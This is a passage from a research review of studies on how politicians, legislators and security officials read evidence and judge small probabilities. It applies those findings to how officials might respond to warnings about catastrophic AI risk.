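Having to defend an answer made politicians more biased and seems to have made citizens less biased. The citizens' improvement, taken alone, could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is too large to be chance.

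When they were not asked for an argument, politicians read both kinds of result more accurately than citizens did, but their attitudes still influenced their reading. Similarly, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* that American government officials knew more political facts than the public did, but their beliefs about those facts were just as divided by party. An official who is well informed about AI may therefore still favour one side when reading about it.

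In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to write an argument looked at the figures for 29 seconds, compared with 24 for those who didn't, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The researchers suspect that politicians learn on the job to treat a demand for reasons as a demand to defend their position. In line with this, the requirement had no effect on councillors in their first year of office and a large effect on those who had served longer. The experienced councillors also tended to cite the table when they liked it and to bring up other matters, such as fairness or staff training, when they didn't. The team looked for these patterns only after seeing the main result, so they are suggestive at best.

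### Officials who moved with the experts

American policymakers look much more open-minded in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021). In a national survey, Lee showed local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. He chose the debates so that the findings would sometimes be awkward for Republicans and sometimes for Democrats. In both cases, policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence.

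Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found Lee's study "nearly perfectly replicable". This is good evidence against errors in the analysis, but weaker evidence of how a new group of officials would respond.

Officials also act on research in their actual work, outside of surveys. In *How research affects policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with municipal governments in Brazil and found that mayors changed their beliefs when they saw research findings. Informing mayors about an effective policy made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

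Whether officials can tell good evidence from bad is less clear. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, by Bergan and three colleagues in Good Authority, describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while small studies and anecdotes barely changed it. Ideology had no consistent effect on how officials rated the evidence. When the evidence was strong, conservatives were still harder to persuade about cash assistance, but the ideological divide over rent control disappeared.

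*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* has a much larger sample, 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies, but its results are less encouraging. The politicians gave somewhat less weight to unreliable evidence, but most still treated it as informative. When the claimed effect of a policy was large, weak evidence persuaded them as much as strong evidence did. It makes sense to care about effect size, but a poor study that claims a large effect can then have too much influence.

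### Why the results differ

The Danish and American findings conflict less than they appear to. Lee measured whether policymakers moved towards the evidence, while the Danish teams measured whether attitudes affected how well councillors read it. Both can happen at once. Suppose two legislators put the chance that a policy works at 30%, and the evidence ought to raise that to 70%. If the first moves to 65% and the second, who dislikes the policy, moves to 45%, both have moved in the right direction, but the second is still biased.

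The tasks also leave different amounts of room for error. Lee's policymakers read what experts had concluded. An official who reads "most experts find that this policy fails" may reject the statement but is unlikely to mistake it for the opposite. The Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion themselves, and someone who dislikes where a calculation is heading can stop early.

Perhaps the councillors were reacting to an issue tied to their values, while Lee's policymakers saw more technical questions. This can be only part of the explanation, because Lee deliberately chose findings that challenge one party or the other. The tone of the debate may also matter. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, an experiment on citizens' opinions, found what its title states. Councillors whose party has spent years fighting over private contractors may face a more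 hostile context than respondents to most policy surveys do.

Letting officials answer in private does not seem to be enough to prevent bias either. The first group of Danish councillors filled in an online survey with no opponent to face, and they still misread unwelcome tables. The prospect of a public argument made this existing bias worse.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, come closest to isolating the effect of arguing. They rely on the principle that the order in which a rational person receives two pieces of information should not affect her final view. She should reach the same view whether she learns that her party supports a proposal before or after reading a criticism of it. But if knowing her party's position makes her skim the criticism, the order will matter.

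In the first study, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot propositions, and each saw some politicians' endorsements and a reason for or against. Compared with an endorsement from the other party, one from their own party raised their stated chance of voting for a proposition by about 12 points. A reason in favour, compared with one against, raised it by only about 5. Seeing the endorsement before the reason made no detectable difference, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small effect. So people may just have thought that their party's support was informative, rather than following it blindly.

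The second study randomly assigned another 1,500 people to write an argument for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the background material, people arguing for the proposition ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people arguing against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 points. The extra 5 points indicate motivated reasoning, since everyone had the same kinds of information by the end.

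These participants were members of the public, and Little and Nunnari only speculate that politicians may be more biased because they argue for a living. Their result still helps make sense of the Danish one. A citizen who has to justify an answer can read the table first and then pick the side that is easiest to defend. An experienced councillor already has a side, so when she is asked for an argument, she is like a participant who knew her assignment before reading.

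### Doubting the messenger

An official who hears a warning and barely changes her mind may be reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds someone gave a claim before hearing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

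Suppose that two legislators each see a 10% chance that a new class of AI models could help a small group build a biological weapon. A research institute then warns that it could. Both legislators think the institute would almost certainly warn them of a real danger, with a probability of 90%. The first thinks it would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time. The second thinks it lives off alarming people and would warn of a nonexistent danger 80% of the time. (All of these figures are invented.)

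| | Before | After a warning | If the institute had stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator who trusts the institute | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Legislator who distrusts it | 10% | 11% | 5% |

For the first legislator, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. For the second, it is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, so the warning barely changes the odds. An observer who trusts the institute will think the second legislator is ignoring the evidence, when the two actually disagree about how far to trust the institute.

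The same legislator should respond strongly to a messenger with nothing to gain. If she thinks that a company selling these models would admit to a real danger half the time but would warn of a nonexistent one only 2% of the time, a warning from the company should take her from 10% to about 74%. (If she suspects that companies exaggerate the power of their products to impress investors, the 2% is too low and she should move less.)

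Officials' response to evidence depends on who sends it, even when the policy has little ideological content. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering 5,678 municipalities in Spain. Think tanks, newspapers and a research institution sent local governments the same research, which showed that improving a town's Wikipedia page attracts tourists. Adoption rose by more than 65%, relative to municipalities that received nothing, when the sender shared the local government's ideology, but there was no significant effect when the sender was from the other side.

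The officials were about equally likely to open the full information whoever had sent it. But in a follow-up survey of 1,600 policymakers, García-Hombrados and colleagues found that respondents changed their beliefs less when research came from an opposing think tank. Research from a think tank with no obvious ideology changed beliefs as much as research from a friendly one. These results don't settle whether the officials were being unreasonable, because opposing think tanks may really be less reliable guides to what a town should do. However, it is hard to see why a think tank would mislead officials about Wikipedia.

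Bayes' rule also takes the distrust as given, and the distrust may itself be motivated. The second legislator might have decided that the institute is alarmist because she doesn't want to regulate AI, and her update would still follow Bayes' rule.

### Warnings about AI

The experiments suggest that officials' prior attitudes will affect how they read evidence about AI risk, and more so among elected politicians than among career staff. The direction of the effect depends on the attitude, and party may not predict it well, despite any divisions among American state legislators. A legislator who thinks China is close behind has a reason to hope that a warning is wrong, because accepting it might mean slowing down. Another may welcome the same warning because she dislikes large technology companies, and a third may resist it because she dislikes regulation. Many officials will hold several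 of these attitudes at once, and someone who wants both to beat China and to rein in the technology companies has motives both to reject the warning and to accept it.

Anyone trying to predict how an official will read a warning would therefore have to ask beforehand what the official thinks about China, industry and regulation, as the Danish researchers asked about private contractors.

The bias should also make officials too quick to believe evidence they like. Danish councillors accepted welcome results more readily than the placebo groups accepted neutral ones, so officials who already want to restrain AI companies will probably accept some weak warnings. Officials who favour racing likewise have little reason to scrutinise evidence for it, such as an estimate that a rival is six months behind, even though that estimate is at least as disputable as a safety test.

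The size of the bias is harder to predict. Evidence about AI catastrophe rarely has one correct reading, so officials' attitudes can affect how they interpret it more than they could with a table of satisfaction rates. But Danish parties have argued about private provision for decades, while many legislators have only recently had to form a view on AI. Their attitudes may still be too weak to distort their judgment much. If so, the bias will grow as parties and governments commit to positions, and the best time to show officials evidence is before then.

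For the same reason, groups that brief lawmakers on extinction risk might get a fairer reading in a private meeting than at a public hearing, where a legislator has to defend what she has already told voters. Making the briefing longer probably wouldn't help much. Having it come from a neutral sender, or one the legislator already trusts, seems more likely to help, although the evidence for this comes from tourism and similar local matters.

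### Telling dismissal from doubt

Researchers could apply some of the Danish method directly to AI risk. They could show legislators a table of how often two AI models failed a set of safety tests, calling the models A and B for some legislators and American and Chinese for others. If legislators who are hostile to China misread the table more often when the American model does worse, and the difference disappears when the models are called A and B, then scepticism about the tests can't fully explain their mistakes. But this works only for evidence with a right answer, and most disputes about catastrophic risk are over what such tests mean.

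For those disputes, it would help to get officials to commit themselves in advance. Before a testing institute publishes its results, a researcher could ask a minister how much a failed test would change her estimate of the danger. If she says it would double her estimate, but then finds the test badly designed once a model has failed, her reasoning looks motivated. If she said from the start that the test was worthless, she is at least consistent, and critics should argue with her about the test. Asking only after the results are out is much less useful, because anyone confident that the models are safe will sincerely think less of a test that suggests otherwise.

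An official who dismisses an institute's warnings but not its reassurances isn't necessarily biased. The distrustful legislator in the example above is right to treat the two differently, because silence from an alarmist is more informative than another alarm. But she can't treat both as reassuring, because then she isn't responding to the institute at all. If a warning makes her less worried because the institute always raises false alarms, its silence should make her more worried.

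Little and Nunnari's test would also work on officials. Researchers could ask legislators to speak for or against a law on testing AI models before release, telling some their side before they read the evidence and others afterwards. Reasonable doubt about the evidence should be the same in both groups, so if those who knew their side in advance end up further apart in their views, the assignment has changed how they read. A parliament could then have members hear the evidence before their parties take a position.

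## Studies of how security officials judge and hear probabilities

Even an official who reads a warning about AI without bias has to judge how likely the harm is, or work out what an analyst meant by calling it unlikely. Researchers have tested both skills on military officers, diplomats and intelligence analysts, mostly with questions about wars, economies and foreign governments. Nobody can score the accuracy of a security official's estimate of AI catastrophe, so these tests are the closest evidence on how far to trust it. However, they support several predictions that conflict when applied to the same warning.

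### How sure officials are, and how often they are right

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries who were studying at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part, so the study largely avoids the problem of low response rates in research on legislators.

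Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 estimates. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they were certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

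Friedman compared the officials with online workers who took the survey given to one of the classes, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The table shows how often statements proved true.

| Stated chance | Officials | Online workers | Tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials were about as overconfident as the online workers. The tournament volunteers did much better, but they answered different questions.

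Friedman graded individuals with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who gives a 75% chance to a true statement scores 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25 because they were so overconfident. They did have some relevant knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often.

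These figures depend on the questions. People tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a researcher who picks surprising facts can make almost anyone look overconfident. Friedman got similar results from virtually any subset of his questions, so a few trick questions don't explain them, but the whole set may have been hard. The overconfidence is probably real, since it appeared in all 19 classes, but an official who says she is 90% sure of something in her own field is likely to be right more than 57% of the time.

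The officials were further off about statements they thought likely than about those they thought unlikely. Their estimates were off by 33 points when they said 90% and by 22 points when they said 10%. This suggests that they believe false statements more easily than they reject true ones, though it could be an accident of which statements Friedman chose. To check, he randomly gave officials one of two opposite versions of a question. For example, half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less because of possible ties. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

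If the excess is split evenly, asking about a possibility adds about five points to its apparent chance. This matters little when the true chance is 50%, but it would make a 1% danger look like a 6% one. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for such remote possibilities. It may well be smaller, since the officials were choosing between two credible answers, Boko Haram and ISIS.

Friedman's remedy is to estimate several possibilities together. In 2002, American analysts considered whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were in fact for conventional rockets. An analyst who had to divide 100% among centrifuges, rockets and other uses would have found it harder to be so sure the tubes were for centrifuges. An adviser on AI and biological weapons could ask an official to divide 100% among a successful attack, a failed attempt and no attempt, instead of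 asking only how likely a successful attack is.

A much simpler remedy also helped. In some surveys, a random group of 689 officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a graph that showed this. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who didn't read this. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Friedman also surveyed each official only once, so he couldn't see whether the improvement lasted.

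Applying the same lesson to AI catastrophe could do harm. Friedman advises officials who think an outcome is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than 10%. This is reasonable for statements like those in his study, since nearly a third of those given a 10% chance were true. But an official who had good grounds for putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and then moved most of the way to 40%, would end up with a far worse estimate.

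### Intelligence analysts who were too cautious

Analysts in one Canadian office made the opposite mistake in their actual work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 government analysts over about six years. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened.

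The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they had said, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts and found the same underconfidence in the 2,013 they could score. It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

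These analysts may have done so much better than the officials at military colleges because they were specialists, had more time, and had managers who reviewed what they wrote. They also partly chose what to forecast, whereas Friedman chose the questions in his surveys. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether they had come true, and vague forecasts may hide mistakes. But treating the unclear outcomes as partly true or false raised the average score only to 0.090, so leaving them out can't explain much of the difference.

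Caution seems to be part of the reason the Canadian analysts were underconfident. They were most underconfident about questions that mattered more to policymakers and about hard questions, which usually make people more overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this is because analysts answer to several sceptical audiences. Accountability made the Danish councillors more biased, perhaps because they had to defend a side, whereas the analysts had to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts.

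Other intelligence records are mixed. Friedman describes two studies of American judgments. In one, 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and then improved. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know whether their own analysts tend to be overconfident or underconfident.

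Whether security officials are overconfident about AI therefore probably depends on how they give their judgments. An official who gives an opinion in a meeting is doing something similar to answering Friedman's survey, and is probably too sure of it. A written assessment that managers have reviewed is more like the Canadian forecasts, and may express too little confidence.

Mandel and Barnes also tested a way to correct the timidity, by pushing each forecast towards 0% or 100%. This reduced the typical gap between the stated chances and how often events happened from 12.7 points to 4.6. It also turned every forecast of 1 in 10 into zero, which worked because the events this office gave a 1 in 10 chance hardly ever happened. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own records. If it were applied to all warnings of catastrophe, a warning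 of a 1 in 10 chance would become a forecast of no chance.

### What changes when officials read numbers

Intelligence agencies usually write probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says this is because numbers might make a judgment look more precise than it is. If this is right, we would expect officials who read numbers to be too ready to act on them and less inclined to ask for more information.

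*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 security officials at two American military colleges. At the first college, 208 officials read three vignettes, about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a foreign country's security forces. A randomly chosen half read the chances in words, and the rest read them as percentages. In one version of the hostage vignette, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria and that special forces would "very likely" get them out alive if they were there. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported acting and how much they supported waiting for more information.

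Officials were no more willing to act when the odds were given in numbers rather than words. Overall, support in the first group was 0.1 points lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. Of the nine combinations of vignette and odds, only the hostage rescue with middling odds showed a clear drop, and one such result in nine could also be chance. But all 199 officials at the second college read this version, and their support was lower with numbers (4.5) than with words (5.3), while their support for waiting was higher (4.1 compared with 3.1). Numbers also made members of the public more cautious.

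The researchers don't know why. Perhaps officials who read numbers think harder, since they can multiply 65% by 80% and see that the rescue has only a 52% chance of saving the hostages, which is worse than "likely" and "very likely" suggest. Or officials may dislike basing a decision on numbers.

Either way, the result gives little support to the British worry about false precision. Its implications for AI are less clear. In the hostage vignette, acting was the risky choice and waiting looked prudent. If a security adviser puts a number on the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, a legislator who becomes more cautious might delay the release of new models, but she might also delay funding the screening scheme until someone does another study.

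When officials made the estimates themselves, they were less accurate with numbers than with phrases. In a second experiment, the 208 officials at the first college judged 35 statements about foreign affairs, some using seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certainly" and others using percentages. Those who used percentages gave more extreme answers, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. Other ways of converting the phrases into numbers shrank the gap to between 6% and 11%. The gap came mostly from the weakest participants, and there was no significant difference among the better half.

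Expressing probabilities in words doesn't eliminate overconfidence, though. In Friedman's larger study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Those they called "remote" were true 12% of the time, which is within the 0% to 14% range that "remote" covered on that scale. An analyst could therefore have correctly called a 12% chance of disaster "remote", and a minister could reasonably have taken that to mean one in a thousand.

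### One phrase for very different chances

Official vocabularies have become more precise since then, but they are still too coarse for small chances. The American scale is set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its lowest phrases, "almost no chance" and "remote", cover chances from 1% to 5%, and it has no phrase for smaller ones. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers everything from just above 0% to about 5%, so a danger with a 1 in 20 chance gets the same description as one with a 1 in a million chance, although the first is 50,000 times as likely.

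The difference can decide whether a policy makes sense. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI-assisted biological attack would do 100 billion worth of harm, and that a screening scheme costing 500 million would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 5%, the scheme prevents 2.5 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only 50 million, a tenth of its cost. A British analyst could correctly write "remote chance" in both cases, so a legislator could not tell from the phrase whether to vote for the scheme.

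The phrase may also lose something between the writer and the reader. An old CIA questionnaire asked staff what percentages they attached to 41 expressions of likelihood, and people in policy offices consistently gave lower figures than intelligence analysts did. If that is still true, a minister will take a warning less seriously than the analyst intended. (The questionnaire offered only multiples of 10%, so it can't show how anyone understands chances of 1% or 2%.)

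Researchers have tried to design better vocabularies for expressing probability. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood phrases better when the definitions were based on evidence of how readers interpret them. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst instead proposes cutting the official scale's seven categories to four, reporting that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the scale. Four categories may be enough for forecasts of elections and peace deals, but the change would probably make the lowest category even wider.

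The British government does distinguish between small probabilities elsewhere. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) sets out a likelihood scale for its public register of national risks, with bands for less than 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, and 1% to 5%. The classified assessment behind the register has used an even smaller figure as its threshold for including an event, which was generally at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

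A catastrophic AI warning still fits poorly in the register. The register classifies the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and officials assess chronic risks with a separate method instead of this scale. It does cover AI where AI worsens a sudden emergency such as a cyberattack. But for each emergency, officials plan for a "reasonable worst case", which excludes highly unlikely extremes, probably including human extinction.

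Officials assess accidents over five years and deliberate attacks over two. If an AI accident and an AI attack each had a 0.3% chance of happening in any year, the accident would be assessed at about 1.5% and the attack at about 0.6%, so they would fall in different bands.

### Why a track record teaches little about rare disasters

The usual way to improve probability judgments is feedback. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether it rained, are well calibrated. Feedback works much less well for rare events, and the Brier score shows why.

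Suppose an official judges many dangers, each with a true chance of 1%. If she always answers 0%, she scores 1 in the one case in a hundred when the event happens and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.0100. If she always answers 1%, she scores 0.9801 when the event happens and 0.0001 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.0099. More generally, if the true chance is *p* and she answers *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Her answer doesn't affect the first term, and the second is tiny when *f* and *p* are both small.

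| Answer when the true chance is 1% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 5% | 0.0115 |
| 10% | 0.0180 |

An official who dismisses every such danger therefore scores almost as well as one who correctly gives each a 1% chance, and better than one who rounds 1% up to 5%. In the short run she may even score best, because there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens in 100 such judgments, which would give her a perfect score.

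The Canadian analysts had another reason to round down. Their scale had no value between 0 and 1 in 10, so an analyst who thought something had a 1% chance had to either call it impossible, which would have scored better, or overstate its probability tenfold.

A different rule, logarithmic scoring, would penalize dismissal more. It uses the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to what happened, so someone who answered 0% for an event that then happened gets an infinitely bad score. But when Friedman and colleagues tried this rule in their 2017 study, they replaced every answer of 0% with 1% to avoid infinite scores, which removed the difference between dismissing an event and giving it a 1% chance, the difference that matters here. Even without that adjustment, the penalty would come only after the disaster.

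Officials can still get useful feedback on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. A security adviser might forecast whether a model will pass a test of biological knowledge, whether its safeguards will survive an outside attempt to break them, and whether anyone will try to misuse it within a year. These events happen often enough for officials to score the forecasts. A good record would be some reason to trust the adviser's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though not a strong one, because most of the disagreement may be about whether these steps would end in catastrophe.

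### What officials do with a stated 1%

An official who accepts an estimate of 1% must still decide how much weight to give it. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself as the weight, but prospect theory replaces it with a separate decision weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula for the weight of a stated probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

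The number γ describes how far a person's weights depart from the stated probabilities. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it at 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

| Stated chance of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 90% | 77% |

People give a stated 1% chance about four times as much weight as they should. Someone can know that a risk is 1%, not 4%, and still pay four times too much to eliminate it.

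Whether an official will pay too much also depends on how she values the loss. With the mild curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, she would pay up to 2.6 billion to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100 billion, though the expected loss is only 1 billion. With the square-root curve from the disease problem, she would pay up to about 160 million. The square-root curve bends too sharply to describe how most people feel about losing money, but it may be roughly right for deaths, since people find it hard to feel that a million deaths are ten times as bad as a hundred thousand. If so, an official could overweight the probability of an AI catastrophe and still spend too little on preventing it.

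The findings above apply to people who read the odds. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared such people with others who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons that each drew a random outcome. One choice was between losing 3 units for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. The second group's choices suggest that they gave the rare loss too little weight.

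Small samples explain much of this underweighting of rare events. People typically drew about 15 times in all, seven or eight from each button, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event that has a 10% chance on each draw. But people can also underweight a rare event when they know its odds. Jessup, Bishara and Busemeyer, in *Feedback Produces Divergence from Prospect Theory in Descriptive Choice* (2008), told everyone the odds but showed only some people the result of each choice. Those who saw results gave small chances less weight than those who didn't.

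Officials learn about AI risk both by reading warnings that state probabilities and by seeing years pass without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, ten quiet years would still be about 90% likely, so they are hardly evidence that the danger is smaller. The experiments suggest that officials will treat them as evidence anyway. A new minister reading her first briefing may therefore overweight a 1% chance, while a civil servant who has read the same warning every year for a decade may underweight it.

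In both real and experimental insurance markets, some people ignore unlikely losses and others overweight them. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid for insurance against losses of varying likelihood. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that people react to very unlikely events in these two ways, so the smooth curve in the formula is unreliable for probabilities near zero.

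People can also move from one group to the other. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther found in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (2012) that American households typically kept flood insurance for only two to four years. Some had moved house, but many seem to have given up insurance they still needed.

None of these studies of weighting tested security officials. The closest evidence from officials of any kind is still Linde and Vis's experiment with Dutch members of parliament.

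### Which reaction to expect

Suppose a legislator hears the warning about AI and biological weapons, and the right estimate is 1%. Friedman's results from paired questions predict that she will believe the warning too readily, because her adviser presented it as a hypothesis. But if she already thinks the idea is far-fetched, Friedman's other results predict that she will dismiss it too confidently, since the officials who were certain that a statement was false were often wrong. And if she accepts the 1% estimate, prospect theory predicts that she will give it too much weight.

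Belief and overweighting both exaggerate the danger, while dismissal understates it. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the legislator wrongly puts the chance at 0.2% and then weights that figure as the formula predicts, she will act as though it were about 1.3%, which is close to the right answer. So a sensible decision about AI safety doesn't show that an official judged the probability well.

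The form of the briefing probably matters most. If an adviser names a single threat without giving a number, the legislator has to estimate the chance herself. She is then likely to err by believing in the threat too strongly or dismissing it too readily, depending largely on her prior attitude. If the adviser gives a number from a source she trusts, she has less room to misjudge the chance but is more likely to overweight it. Years of warnings without a disaster make her more likely to underweight it. If the adviser writes only "remote chance", the legislator can read it as almost any small number, including one that justifies what she already wanted to do.

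Officials may treat a risk as zero when its probability falls below some level. An adviser can move a risk across that level by changing the time period, since a 1% annual risk is about 26% over 30 years. A British government review of unlikely but severe risks, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), repeatedly urged officials to bring in outside experts and to be ready to consider unlikely events. That advice would help keep officials from dismissing such risks, but it would do nothing to stop them from giving those risks too much weight.

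Researchers could test these predictions on security officials fairly cheaply. They could describe an AI threat alone or alongside its alternatives, and express its chance as "remote", 1% or 0.1%. Each official would then state her own probability and the most she would spend to halve it, which would separate how likely she thinks the threat is from how much weight she gives that probability. The researchers would have to report the whole spread of answers, because if half of the officials would spend nothing and the other half would spend twice the right amount, the average would look correct.

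## Experiments and surveys about AI itself

The experiments described so far were about diseases, loans, schools and wars. A few researchers have asked officials about AI directly, so their results are closer in subject to government judgments of AI risk. But the largest of their experiments measured only whether officials were interested, and the surveys of how dangerous officials think AI is had no randomized element.

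### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email nearly all American state legislative offices, more than 7,300 in total. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, as they describe in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information, and the control versions only introduced the think tank. Each type had one version that emphasized technological competition and another that emphasized ethics. A competition story might describe growing rivalry between the United States and China, while an ethics story might describe Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

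The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control emails (an invented figure), a 34% increase would bring that to only 13.4%. The two frames did equally well, whichever party the legislator belonged to. Engagement was higher in well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

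The comparison with the control group is less informative than it looks, because the control emails linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet about AI. Legislators may be more interested in opening a fact sheet on AI than a home page. The comparison between the two frames doesn't have this problem. It is also the one relevant to AI policy, because the competition emails made a version of the race argument.

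The ethics emails did not include the safety argument, though. A wrongful arrest has already happened to a known person, so legislators can take it seriously without estimating a small probability. The experiment shows that in 2021 legislators were no more interested in a message about rivalry with China than in one about social harms, but not how either message would have compared with a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

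### Why a click is not a policy judgment

In their article for LSE, Schiff and Schiff call stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but their experiment measured engagement, not persuasion. A legislator who opens a story about China because she fears falling behind counts as engaged, and so does one who thinks the threat is overblown and wants to see the argument. Engagement could therefore have been equal even if the competition emails made legislators much keener to race and the ethics emails changed no minds. In many offices, a staff member probably clicked rather than the legislator.

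*Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To* uses the same measure more modestly. About four weeks before an election, researchers emailed party candidates offering a report on climate change or public schools, and treated a click as a sign of attention. That seems to me a fair reading of a click, and attention matters because officials can't act on a warning they never open.

 

Stories that attract attention may also reduce support for a policy. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The result may not carry over to AI, which is a much less familiar subject than childcare, but it is a good reason not to treat clicks as evidence of support.

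Legislators' positions on real bills would be a better outcome to measure. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes meeting with about 75 members of a state legislature in the American South to brief them on pending bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. He could then compare, for each bill, the positions of members he had briefed on it with those of members he hadn't.

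The same design would work for bills on AI, with some briefings making the race argument and others the safety argument. But legislators talk to each other, and if briefed members change others' minds by passing on what they heard, the comparison will understate the effect.

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this on AI risk. The study of British members of parliament and automated nuclear systems comes closest, but it did not test how fast officials want a country to develop AI or how they respond to a 1% chance of catastrophe.

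### Legislators who agreed on the risks and split on the remedy

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up survey that, unlike the email experiment, collected legislators' opinions. It covered 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, only about 2% of those invited. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Respondents resembled their colleagues in sex and length of service, but they were probably more interested in AI than the legislators who ignored the survey.

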